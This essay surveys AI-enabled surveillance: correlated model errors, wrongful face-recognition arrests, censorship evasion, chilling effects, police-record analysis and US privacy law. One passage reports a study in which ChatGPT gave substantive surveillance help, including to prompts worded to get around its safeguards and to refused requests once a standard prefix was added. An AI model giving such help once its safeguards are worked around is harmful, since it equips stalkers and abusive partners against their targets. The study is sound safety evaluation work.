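AI models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84 percent, while the best single model scored 91 percent. On 98 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

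*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to agree more when they share a developer or a basic design. More accurate models were also more likely to make the same mistakes, so buying two better models may not prevent shared mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

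None of these tests involved surveillance, so they can't show which row of the table a real agency would be in. The 87 percent figure also measures which wrong answer the models chose, not how often a second model repeated the first one's error. But the likely causes of shared errors apply to surveillance too. A novelist's questions about poisons could look suspicious to any model that is given only the questions. A useful second check would use different evidence, such as the novelist's publishing contract.

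### Arrests after false face matches

In August 2024, Florida police arrested Robert Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. A sheriff's office employee had run grainy surveillance images through face recognition software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photo out of a lineup. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), by the ACLU, the civil liberties group representing Dillon, explains that the lineup was a poor check because the software looks for people who resemble the suspect. A witness who sees the software's match among random faces is therefore likely to make the same mistake.

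Police also had evidence that did not depend on Dillon's face. A McDonald's employee had said the suspect was a regular customer, and a search of license-plate cameras had not found Dillon's car near the restaurant. According to the lawsuit, the police did not tell the court about either. The complaint, quoted by Common Dreams, says "the officers built a case to confirm" the software's result.

Psychologists call this kind of deference automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some people an automated aid during simulated flight tasks. When the aid failed to point out a problem, those people missed it more often than people who had no aid. The Federation of American Scientists notes that face-matching software is often more accurate than people and makes its errors on hard cases, so a reviewer may be unable to spot them even when paying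 attention.

People are more tempted to defer to software when it gives a confident-looking score. Police described Dillon's result as a 93 percent match, according to News4JAX (2026), but such a score may not be the probability that the match is right. Even if software wrongly matched only one pair of faces in a million, comparing a photo with 10 million faces would produce about ten false matches, and all ten people would resemble the suspect. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that language models also tended to overstate their confidence when asked for it, though newer models may do better.

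The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. By June the ACLU knew of 15, while Dillon's lawyers put the number since 2019 at more than two dozen. These numbers are small compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York police alone made with the help of face recognition in its first five years of use. But a wrongful arrest becomes known only when someone proves and publicizes it, so nobody knows the true error rate.

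A face recognition system can have a low average error rate and still fail badly for some groups. In government tests with good photos, one leading system wrongly matched about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. Estimates for such narrow groups are uncertain, and the chief scientist of a face recognition company said the gap between racial groups was only about 1.5-fold in practice.

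### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose an agency spends $10 acting on each flag, gains $1,000 from each real target it catches, and costs each innocent person it flags $100 in time and missed work. In the first example, with 990 correct flags and 50,000 false ones, the agency spends about $510,000 and gains $990,000, so it has reason to continue. The innocent people lose about $5 million in total. If the agency had to compensate them, it would either stop or pay for more careful checks.

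The losses after an arrest are far larger. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after software matched him to a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* reports that Jalil Richardson, a father of ten from North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville and lost his job and home. Dillon had to borrow money and pledge the title to his truck to make bail.

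Clearing a wrongly arrested person's record can also take a long time. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports on Dillon, whose wrongful arrest in a Jacksonville investigation cost him $45,000. Officials failed to expunge a police report on the case despite a judge's order, and the ACLU says his mugshot is still online.

Lawsuits can make the police pay for some of the harm false alarms cause. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar suit proceed, ruling that police may not arrest people "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion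 by AI". The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, had shown that he was not at the bank when someone presented a fraudulent check, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). But such cases take years, and few people will sue over a lost afternoon or a blocked account.

People in China had even less recourse during the Covid-19 pandemic. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine someone to their home. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the system sent people into quarantine by mistake, without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly gave bank customers red codes to stop them from traveling to a protest over their frozen savings. People with red codes could not easily tell whether they had received them because of an infection risk,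 an error or a deliberate decision.

### How people hide from monitoring

Workers can fool simple activity trackers with devices that move the mouse or software that imitates typing. In 2024, the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations of faking keyboard activity. Software that reads documents and messages could detect that someone was active for six hours without writing anything, but it could also wrongly flag an employee who had spent the day thinking or reading on paper. Employees could respond by having an AI model write plausible messages for the software to read, which would be of no value to the employer.

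Chinese internet users get around censors with homophones, puns and cultural references. Law (2026) writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that people still have to make the final decision in ambiguous cases, partly because this slang is hard for outsiders and software to interpret. In the protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a filter to detect.

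Law, an exiled Hong Kong activist, has reason to stress the censors' weaknesses, but he also describes one of their successes. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese platforms quickly suppressed discussion of it, and a WeChat user found that a joke about immortality he had sent privately to a colleague never arrived. Censors can block a topic they didn't anticipate if they can add it to the filter within hours.

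A general language model may work out a new code word from the rest of the conversation, as a person would. Users can keep inventing codes, but a code has to be obscure enough to get past the software and familiar enough for other people to understand. A small group of friends can manage this much more easily than organizers who need to reach thousands of strangers.

Writers can try to disguise their style so that software cannot match an anonymous text to their other work. Dilworth (2026), in *Occluded Oculus*, tested four methods on a single essay:

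- translating it into Spanish and German and back into English
- paraphrasing it line by line
- having a language model rewrite it in the voice of an invented person
- inserting invisible characters, replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, and changing American spellings to British ones

The last method worked best, and the text still looked almost normal to a human reader. But Dilworth acknowledges that a platform could defeat most of it by stripping out the odd characters, and that these characters could draw attention to the writer. Disguising style also doesn't hide the jobs, places and films that people mention, which were the clues the models used in the identification experiments described earlier.

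### Self-censorship

Many people respond to surveillance by avoiding sensitive subjects. This is a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful acts because they expect someone to be watching. Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney argue in an essay on the blog Schneier on Security that AI strengthens this effect by combining constant observation with personalized responses. They think the greatest harm could be to social change. Same-sex relationships and marijuana use gained acceptance partly because people could experiment with them while they were still illegal, and perfect enforcement would have prevented that.

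Arguments about social changes that never happen are hard to test, but researchers can measure what people avoid reading. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. Views fell immediately, and their longer-term trend also changed. Penney also looked at other groups of articles, which makes a general fall in Wikipedia traffic a less likely explanation.

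Some of the fall may have been a return to normal, because the Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the revelations, could have temporarily raised interest in terrorism. Page views also can't show why someone stopped reading, or whether they found the same information elsewhere. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker found a similar fall in Google searches for terms that people thought could get them into trouble with the government. The similar results make a real effect more likely, but both studies examine one unusually well-publicized event. Neither shows how people behave after living with surveillance for years, or how they respond to software that can understand what they write.

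### What silence hides from a ruler

People who fear punishment are easier to control, but it is harder for their rulers to learn what they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma: the more easily a ruler can punish people, the less he can trust them when they say they support him. Timur Kuran, also an economist, used the term preference falsification for publicly expressing views that one does not hold.

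Self-censorship is dangerous for a ruler because it hides how easily a protest could spread. Suppose ten people in a town secretly oppose the government. One would protest alone, another would join if one person were already protesting, a third would join two, and so on. Once the first person protests, all ten end up on the street. A second town is identical except that the second person would wait for two protesters instead of one, so the first protests alone. Until that day, everyone in both towns praises the government, so even a ruler who reads every public post cannot tell the towns apart.

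Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, argues that software trained on what people dare to say will learn little about what they think. He therefore disagrees with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has argued that AI could turn the concentration of information from a weakness of dictatorships into an advantage. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials may also distort the data, by hiding unrest when their superiors demand stability and exaggerating threats when they demand vigilance.

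The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument by scoring 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a censorship model that a Chinese social media company had used. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, he reports that such AI becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially during political crises. People who have censored themselves for years give the AI few examples to learn from of the angry posts they might write in a crisis, which is when censors most need to recognize them.

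Farrell reports that adding more censored posts to the training data barely improved accuracy, while adding uncensored Twitter posts by Chinese speakers improved it significantly. Posts on foreign platforms can therefore help Chinese censors. Law is more skeptical, because people write about politics differently on Weibo and Twitter, and he cites research in which outside data did not make up for the bias in censored data. Both can be true if outside data corrects only part of the bias. Law advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly so that they don't give censors examples of coded language.

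Yang's results may apply less well to today's language models, which learn from text from many countries before anyone adapts them for censorship. The problem still affects these models to some extent, though. Yang (2024) notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, and that the government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia. Yang also studied how well AI recognizes dissent that people express, and even a perfect censorship model could not find opinions they never wrote down.

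### When fear is enough

A ruler who only wants people to stay at home may not need to know what they think. Fear of detection can keep them off the streets even if the software works badly, just as the login notices in American federal prisons could deter inmates whose emails nobody read. Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison expects constant recording to keep citizens "on their best behavior", according to Schneier on Security. The facial recognition results from China suggest that surveillance can reduce unrest, at least for a time.

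Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. The bluff weakens when people see the system fail. Iran installed cameras to detect women who broke its headscarf rules, but many kept breaking them in public. The cameras also did not prevent the huge protests that followed in January 2026, which the government survived by killing thousands of people. It still had soldiers and militias willing to shoot, and a ruler without them is in much greater danger if people stop fearing the cameras.

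Silence harms the watcher more when the watcher needs people's knowledge or honest opinions. A ruler who wants to fix a food shortage before it causes a riot needs someone to report it. An employer needs workers to admit mistakes and share what they know, and some workers already withhold their knowledge for fear of training their replacements. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments set up petition systems and run opinion polls whose results only officials see. Both let officials learn about complaints without letting the public see how widespread they are.

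Covert monitoring of private messages could give a ruler better information than public posts do, because people speak more freely when they think nobody is listening. But to deter people, the ruler has to let them know he is watching. When an arrest relies on a private message, everyone who hears about it also learns that it is risky to write such things down.

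## What individuals can do with the same tools

Reporters, unions and tenants can use a small AI model as cheaply as a police force can, so they too can now analyze records that nobody had time to read before. In the 1990s the science fiction writer David Brin argued that ordinary people would be safest if they could watch the powerful as closely as the powerful watched them, and cheap AI analysis makes that idea easier to test.

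### Two cities with the same cameras

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, Brin imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In the first, only the police see the pictures. In the second, anyone can view any street camera and can also look inside police headquarters, so officers take care to respect a shoplifter's rights when they arrest him. Brin thinks no law can stop cameras from spreading, so people can only choose who may look through them.

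In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) describe people turning cameras on the organizations that watch them, a practice they named after the French words for "below" and "to watch". In 2001 the engineer Steve Mann and his students walked into shops in a Canadian city wearing cameras, and sometimes screens that showed the staff pictures of themselves. Staff objected more in places with more surveillance cameras, such as casinos and jewelry stores, and less when the wearer seemed to be filming on an employer's orders. These were performances, not controlled experiments, but they suggest that people accept a camera more readily when it is used on behalf of an organization. Mann and colleagues also warned that universal watching might serve whoever already held power.

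Bruce Schneier (2008) argues in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* that the same information is more useful to the stronger side. An officer who learns your name can search databases, open a file on you or add you to a watchlist, while learning the officer's name gives you no comparable power.

Schneier also describes a case in which secretly recording the police helped a suspect. In 2005 New York police arrested Erik Crespo, who was 17, over a shooting in an elevator. A detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, but Crespo had recorded the questioning on an MP3 player. After the defense produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges.

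Crespo had a record of what the detective did, and a court could punish the detective for lying about it. Anyone who monitors a more powerful party needs both access to its records and a way to penalize any wrongdoing they reveal. AI mostly cuts the cost of working out what the records show.

Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* replies that individuals can pool their power through unions, lawyers, regulators and campaign groups. He and Schneier agree that the public should be able to watch officials, but disagree about whether ordinary people must give up some privacy in return. Schneier thinks forced openness should apply only to the government. Brin doubts this can last, because elites would decide who counts as elite.

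### Legislators who avoid voting

In April 2024 the news organization CalMatters launched Digital Democracy, a database of votes, speeches and donations in California's legislature. An AI tool scans it and suggests stories to reporters, according to CalMatters' *About Digital Democracy*. Reporters used the database to review more than a million votes and found that Democrats, who control the legislature, voted "no" less than 1 percent of the time (CalMatters, 2024). They often killed bills by not voting, which has the same effect as a "no" but is harder to hold against them. CBS News reported that a popular bill on fentanyl failed after four Democratic senators who opposed it declined to vote.

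The publicity did not end the practice. CalMatters counted at least 15 bills that died for lack of votes in 2023. Its article *California lawmakers keep dodging tough bills by not voting* reports at least 22 in 2025. Both figures are minimums, so they don't show that the practice became more common. After reading that a colleague had never voted "no", one new member, Robert Garcia, decided to do so when he disagreed with a bill. He voted "no" 31 times in 2025, while Democrats averaged fewer than nine.

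Voters can remove a legislator, but they can't tell from the official record whether someone who missed a vote was dodging it or ill, because it marks both the same way. Lobbying groups and fellow legislators know what happened and can retaliate sooner. Former lawmakers told CalMatters that members avoid voting "no" partly for fear of angering these groups and colleagues.

Legislators also control some of the records. Interest groups file letters about bills through an online portal that lawmakers can read but the public cannot. The Legislature refused to give CalMatters access, according to CalMatters' *What are they trying to hide?* (2026). The Assembly handed over letters it had received in January and early February 2026, but only in May, when many of the bills had moved to the other chamber or died. Two bills that would have published the letters online never got a hearing. The office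 of Blanca Pacheco, who chairs the committee responsible, cited technical, privacy and cost problems, although at least ten other states post such letters. Software could summarize the letters within minutes, but a summary is little help to a citizen who receives the letters after the vote.

### Reading police footage

New York police record nearly five million body-camera videos a year, but a court-appointed monitor can review only a couple of thousand by hand, according to Vital City's *Use AI to analyze body-worn camera footage*. The court appointed the monitor after ruling in 2013 that the department's street stops were unconstitutional. Officers must report every stop in which a person is not free to leave, but if they log one as a casual encounter, a reviewer has no particular reason to watch the video.

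The current monitor gave the court a study that used AI to look for these unreported stops (Denerstein, 2026). The researchers trained models on transcripts of encounters that retired judges and the monitor's staff had classified. In tests where guessing would be right half the time, the models distinguished properly reported stops from casual encounters with 91 percent accuracy, but unreported stops from casual encounters with only 73 percent accuracy.

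Even the weaker result could help a reviewer decide what to watch first. In one of the monitor's audit samples, the quarter of encounters that the models rated most suspicious contained over half of the unreported stops, so a reviewer who started there would find them at about twice the usual rate. The researchers write in Vital City that if the whole archive were scanned, the top 1 percent of videos would probably reveal thousands of unreported stops a month. One percent of five million videos a year is about 4,200 a month, so roughly half would have to show an unreported stop for that to be true. The study used samples and did not test this.

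The models also revealed patterns that no single video would show. In casual encounters with Black and Hispanic people, officers used language more typical of a stop, which raised the models' estimated probability of a stop by 5 to 11 percentage points. In 1,770 encounters where officers reported asking permission to search someone, the word "search" appeared in 46 percent and "consent" in 13 percent. Officers often asked "do you mind" instead, and a "no" to that question may mean either agreement or refusal.

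The monitor, unlike most watchers, has a judge's backing, but progress has still been slow. Amsterdam News (2026) reported in August that only 62 percent of searches by the department's specialized units in 2025 were lawful, against a target of 90 percent by the end of the year. Those figures come from the monitor's audits, not the AI study. The department had also violated court orders by failing for more than two years to audit some of its officers' stops.

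Police chiefs who bought similar software when no court had ordered them to could easily lose it. In 2021 the chief in Vallejo, California, hired a company called Truleo to analyze his officers' recordings, and the police union complained that he had not consulted it. He resigned the next year, and his successor canceled the contract. A Truleo employee said the cancellation came after the software began to find unprofessional conduct, according to Open Vallejo's *Under union pressure, Vallejo police chief ends body camera analysis* (2023). Because Truleo lost the contract, the employee's explanation calls for some caution.

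Seattle's police department also dropped Truleo, and its police union accused the department of spying on officers. The union's objections may have mattered more than civil liberties groups' concerns about the public's privacy, according to Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023). The union's leader said in NPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) that he did not oppose the software but wanted to negotiate how the department used it. Call center workers might reasonably ask for the same thing. But police officers also have power over the public, so a union that protects them from their managers may leave the people they stop with less protection.

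### Opening the police files

A 2018 California law gave the public access to files on police shootings, serious injuries and some kinds of misconduct. Journalists filed hundreds of requests just after midnight on the day the law took effect, according to Current's *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records*. They and their university partners later used AI to sort the files, and in August 2025 they published about 1.5 million pages in a searchable database.

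The project also compared what police agencies released with state databases of complaints and uses of force, and found thousands of cases that the agencies should have disclosed, according to its account in the Online News Association's *Police Records Access Project*. Reporters wrote more than 100 stories, including some about "clean record" agreements that had hidden officers' misconduct for decades. A public defender discovered that a sheriff's deputy had earlier taken part in a beating that led to a large civil settlement. The project credits its reporters with changing police practices and inspiring new laws, but it made that claim in an entry for a journalism award.

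In September 2025, the month after the database opened, the Legislature passed a bill that would make police misconduct records harder to get, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *California journalists make secret police records public*. Supporters quoted in a California Legislature analysis said it only let agencies hide the identities of undercover officers whom disclosure could endanger. The bill's author was Pacheco, whose committee later held no hearing on the bills about lobbying letters. The bill became law and appears on a list that the Governor of California (2025) published in October. The timing does not prove that the database prompted the bill, but legislators can restrict access to the records that this kind of scrutiny depends on.

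### What an employer has and a worker may lack

An employer can usually see what a worker does and punish her for it, but a worker who suspects her employer of cheating often starts with no way to check or to punish the employer.

| | Employer watching a worker | Worker watching an employer | What can help the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to records | Owns the computers, messages and time records | Has her payslips, notes and phone | Disclosure laws, court orders, records shared by colleagues |
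| Power to impose a loss | Can cut her shifts, withhold a bonus or dismiss her | Can quit, which hurts only if she is hard to replace | Unions, courts, regulators |

Suppose a warehouse doesn't pay a worker for 20 minutes of each shift, and she works 240 shifts a year. At $18 an hour, it owes her $1,440 for the year. For a few cents, an AI model could calculate the shortfall by comparing her payslips with her messages and her phone's location history. But her employer may dispute her records, and a lawyer who takes a third of any award would earn only $480 from her case. If 500 workers have each lost the same amount, their joint claim is worth $720,000 and the lawyer's share is $240,000. Their combined records are also harder to dismiss as one person's mistake. Brin had this kind of pooling in mind, and a union can organize it.

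Deterring underpayment depends as much on the penalty as on the proof. An employer that only has to repay the wages if caught loses nothing by underpaying. If it must pay double, underpaying stops being profitable once the chance of getting caught reaches 50 percent. Software that checks every payslip could raise the chance that far, provided workers dare to act on the results.

The British Uber drivers described earlier used data protection law to get access to their records, then pooled them for analysis. But the analysis alone gave them no way to make the company pay more.

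Open-source investigators avoid the problem of access by working from public material, such as social media posts, photographs and company registers. The AI agents that identified anonymous forum users could help them find out who runs a shell company or who appears in a video of a beating. Investigators still need someone to act on what they find. In 1991 a Los Angeles resident filmed police officers beating Rodney King. Mann and colleagues note that the film led to the officers' trial but not to their conviction.

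### Partners, landlords and strangers

Some private individuals already have both access to the person they want to watch and power over them. An abusive partner may know the passcode to the victim's phone and can threaten violence or threaten to take the children. A stalker with one victim may be willing to spend every evening watching her, so he doesn't face the labor shortage that the Stasi did. AI helps him more by supplying skills he lacks than by saving him time. For example, if a woman had moved away and changed her username, he could use an identification agent to look for her new accounts.

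A landlord is more likely to weigh the cost. Suppose a tenant pays $1,200 a month for a rent-controlled apartment that would otherwise rent for $2,000. Evicting her would bring in another $9,600 a year, so the landlord may want evidence that she has broken her lease. At Patel's rate, having AI watch the entrance camera would cost $300 a year. If the software mistakes a frequent visitor for an illegal subtenant, the tenant may have to fight an eviction.

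Brin argues that openness helps people catch stalkers and peeping toms. He compares it to a restaurant, where diners rarely eavesdrop because others would notice them leaning over. That works when the victim can see who is watching, but someone whose partner has copied her messages and run them through a language model would see no sign of it.

Victims of harassment can use AI too. A woman who has received hundreds of threatening messages could have a model arrange them into a timeline for a judge. She has the records but no way to threaten the sender with punishment, which the judge can do by issuing a court order.

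Anyone planning to spy on someone can also ask a chatbot for help. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) sent ChatGPT 110 surveillance requests through its public website and got substantive help with 73 of them.

| Type of request | Requests | Substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 55 | 33 (60%) |
| Worded to get around safeguards | 55 | 40 (73%) |

Hussain retried the 22 plain requests that ChatGPT had not helped with, putting a short standard text in front of each, and 8 of them then worked. Of the 40 successful requests worded to get around safeguards, 35 produced answers that neither gave a legal or ethical warning nor suggested a more private alternative.

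Hussain developed the requests partly by testing them on ChatGPT, so the results don't show how often it would help with surveillance requests in general. The study covered only ChatGPT, between March and May 2026, and OpenAI may have changed the product since. One person scored the answers, although two AI judges mostly agreed with the scores. Many requests were also for citywide systems, which a stalker would not build.

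The study measured what ChatGPT would provide, not how much harm its answers could do. Hussain accepts that much of the information is probably available in manuals and forums, and did not test whether a web search would have worked as well. Having the information gathered in one conversation might help a skilled engineer little, but it could do more for most jealous partners, who probably have no technical training.

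## Laws that relied on watching being expensive, and what is replacing them

American police have long been allowed to watch people in public without a warrant. They rarely followed anyone around the clock for a month, because that took a team of agents and several cars. That expense gave most people a protection that no legislature had written down. The legal scholar Harry Surden calls this a structural right, meaning a barrier of cost or difficulty that prevents something the law allows. A cheaper method of surveillance can remove it without any change in the law.

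Surden, as Bankston and Soltani describe him, advises lawmakers to write a new legal protection when technology removes a practical one. American courts have done this for some location records. Congress has done much less, and by early 2026 one of the limits on the US military's use of AI for surveillance was a clause in a supplier's contract.

### From a month of tracking to two hours

In the 1980s, the Supreme Court held that drivers had no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads, so police could follow a car with a radio beeper without a warrant. It left open whether the same rule would apply if police became able to watch any citizen 24 hours a day.

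In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had used a GPS device to track a suspect's car for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, but disagreed about why. The majority's reason was that police had physically attached the device to the car. That reasoning offers little protection against tracking a phone, which police can do without touching it.

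Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, objected to the length of the tracking. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense of following a car for four weeks. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so five justices held that view, though none of them said how many days were too many.

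In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. Until then, courts had generally held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company.

The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026. Police had a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that were within 150 meters of a Virginia credit union around the time it was robbed. Google eventually gave them three names and about two hours of location data on Okello Chatrie. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to share his location. The majority answered that even two hours of data can reveal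 very private activities, and that people do not give up their constitutional rights by accepting an app's terms.

Alito dissented, partly because the records covered a short time around a public place. This fits his opinion in *Jones*, since an officer could always have watched one person for two hours. But no officer could have worked out afterward everyone who had been near the credit union. Google's database let the police do that, because hundreds of millions of people had turned on Google's location history.

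The ruling may not help Chatrie, because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant turns out to be invalid. The justices left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant in his case was valid. Google has stopped keeping location histories on its servers, so the decision matters more for the many other apps that still collect such records.

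### A test based on price

Alito's opinion in *Jones* relied on the falling cost of tracking but gave no figures. Bankston and Soltani proposed that judges find a violation of a reasonable expectation of privacy, and apply the Fourth Amendment, when a new technique costs at most a tenth as much as the one it replaces. The table uses their estimates for 28 days of tracking.

| New technique | Older technique | How many times cheaper | Does the Fourth Amendment apply? |
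|---|---|---|---|
| Radio beeper | Team of five cars | 2.6 | No |
| GPS device | Radio beeper | 295 | Yes |
| GPS device | Team of five cars | 770 | Yes |
| Phone location from Sprint | Radio beeper | 2,400 | Yes |

These answers match the Supreme Court's treatment of beepers and GPS, although Bankston and Soltani designed the test with those cases in mind. They argued that even brief phone tracking needed protection, because one day of it cost less than a twentieth as much as a day of tracking with a beeper. Twelve years later, the majority in *Chatrie* reached a similar result by looking at what the records reveal.

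An advantage of the test is that judges don't have to guess what the public expects. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has pointed out that very few people know how common different kinds of surveillance are. To the objection that the test penalizes the police for being efficient, Bankston and Soltani reply that efficiency is desirable, but that a sudden, very large increase in police power needs new legal limits. Officers could still use the cheap method if they first persuaded a judge.

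Bankston and Soltani admit that their tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Gradual change is a bigger problem. If the cost of a technique falls by two-thirds every two years, no single drop is tenfold, but after six years the technique costs 1/27 as much. The two would compare each generation of technology with the previous one, which leaves room to argue about where a generation begins.

AI reading would easily pass Bankston and Soltani's tenfold threshold. By the earlier estimates, a small model can read everything a person says in a year for $0.84, about 1/14,000 of what a human reader would cost. But they limited their proposal to location tracking, and Fourth Amendment cases have mostly depended on how the police obtained information. Police who lawfully hold a million messages have generally not needed new permission to read them faster.

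### Records the government can buy

After *Chatrie*, police who demand two hours of someone's location history from a technology company are carrying out a search. But an agency can often buy similar records from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, much of it gathered by phone apps. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, federal agencies argue that they need no warrant to buy this data because they are not forcing anyone to hand it over.

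*Chatrie* weakens this argument but does not defeat it. If people keep their privacy rights when they accept an app's terms, it is harder to claim that they gave up those rights before the broker sold the data. But the majority wrote about police who "demand" records, and a judge could decide that a voluntary sale is different, even though the effect on the person tracked is much the same.

The Pentagon admits to buying such data but has not revealed how much. Just Security describes several purchases that came to light through the press and lawmakers:

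- US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency received phone location data that included people in the United States.
- Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by more than 100 billion records a day.

After Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress first restricted the program and later ended it. That program covered only phone records, but agencies can now buy data on people's movements, browsing, finances and use of apps. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain sensitive data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate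 never took it up. Similar bills, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act, are pending.

A 2024 policy calls for intelligence agencies to give extra protection to sensitive data they buy. But each agency decides what is sensitive, using vague standards such as whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information. The policy doesn't name location data as sensitive, though the Supreme Court has twice treated it that way.

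AI makes such data more useful. Older software mostly linked records that shared a name or phone number, while a language model can also draw conclusions from what people write. Just Security warns that an analyst could ask a model which people in a dataset are likely to join a protest against immigration enforcement. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to keep files on at least 100,000 Americans, including civil rights and antiwar activists. A small model could read everything 100,000 people say for about $84,000 a year, if the Army had a record of it.

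British intelligence agencies also secretly built large databases. The campaign group Privacy International challenged the agencies before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which ruled in 2016 that they had collected bulk data for more than a decade without adequate safeguards. The breach ended only in 2015, after the government admitted that the databases existed. Parliament then set rules for the databases, but in 2024 it relaxed them for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

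### The June 2026 memorandum

In 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum on the use of AI in national security and a framework that prohibited certain uses, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. Just Security considered the framework an important step but thought it left agencies too much discretion and relied almost entirely on internal oversight.

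President Trump replaced both documents on June 5, 2026. His administration argued that earlier rules had slowed the adoption of AI and made the military dependent on single suppliers. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies may not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and their heads are accountable for protecting civil liberties. But agencies consider their data purchases lawful, so this ban does not stop them. No one can sue to enforce the memorandum, either.

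The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to issue a more detailed policy on how national security agencies should govern AI. It is not clear whether they met the deadline. A policy that names forbidden uses, as the 2024 framework did, would restrict agencies more than the general promise does. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so the public will not see all the rules.

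Its rules for suppliers are more specific. Agencies must make sure no company can block, disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant exceptions for up to a year. The White House issued these rules a few months after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over a contract.

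### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Their contracts allowed them to use it to analyze foreign intelligence and even to conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

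The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for either use and might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it disagreed.

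The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and military commanders, not a company, should decide how to use a lawful tool. A spokesperson quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was already illegal. Officials also worried about relying on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

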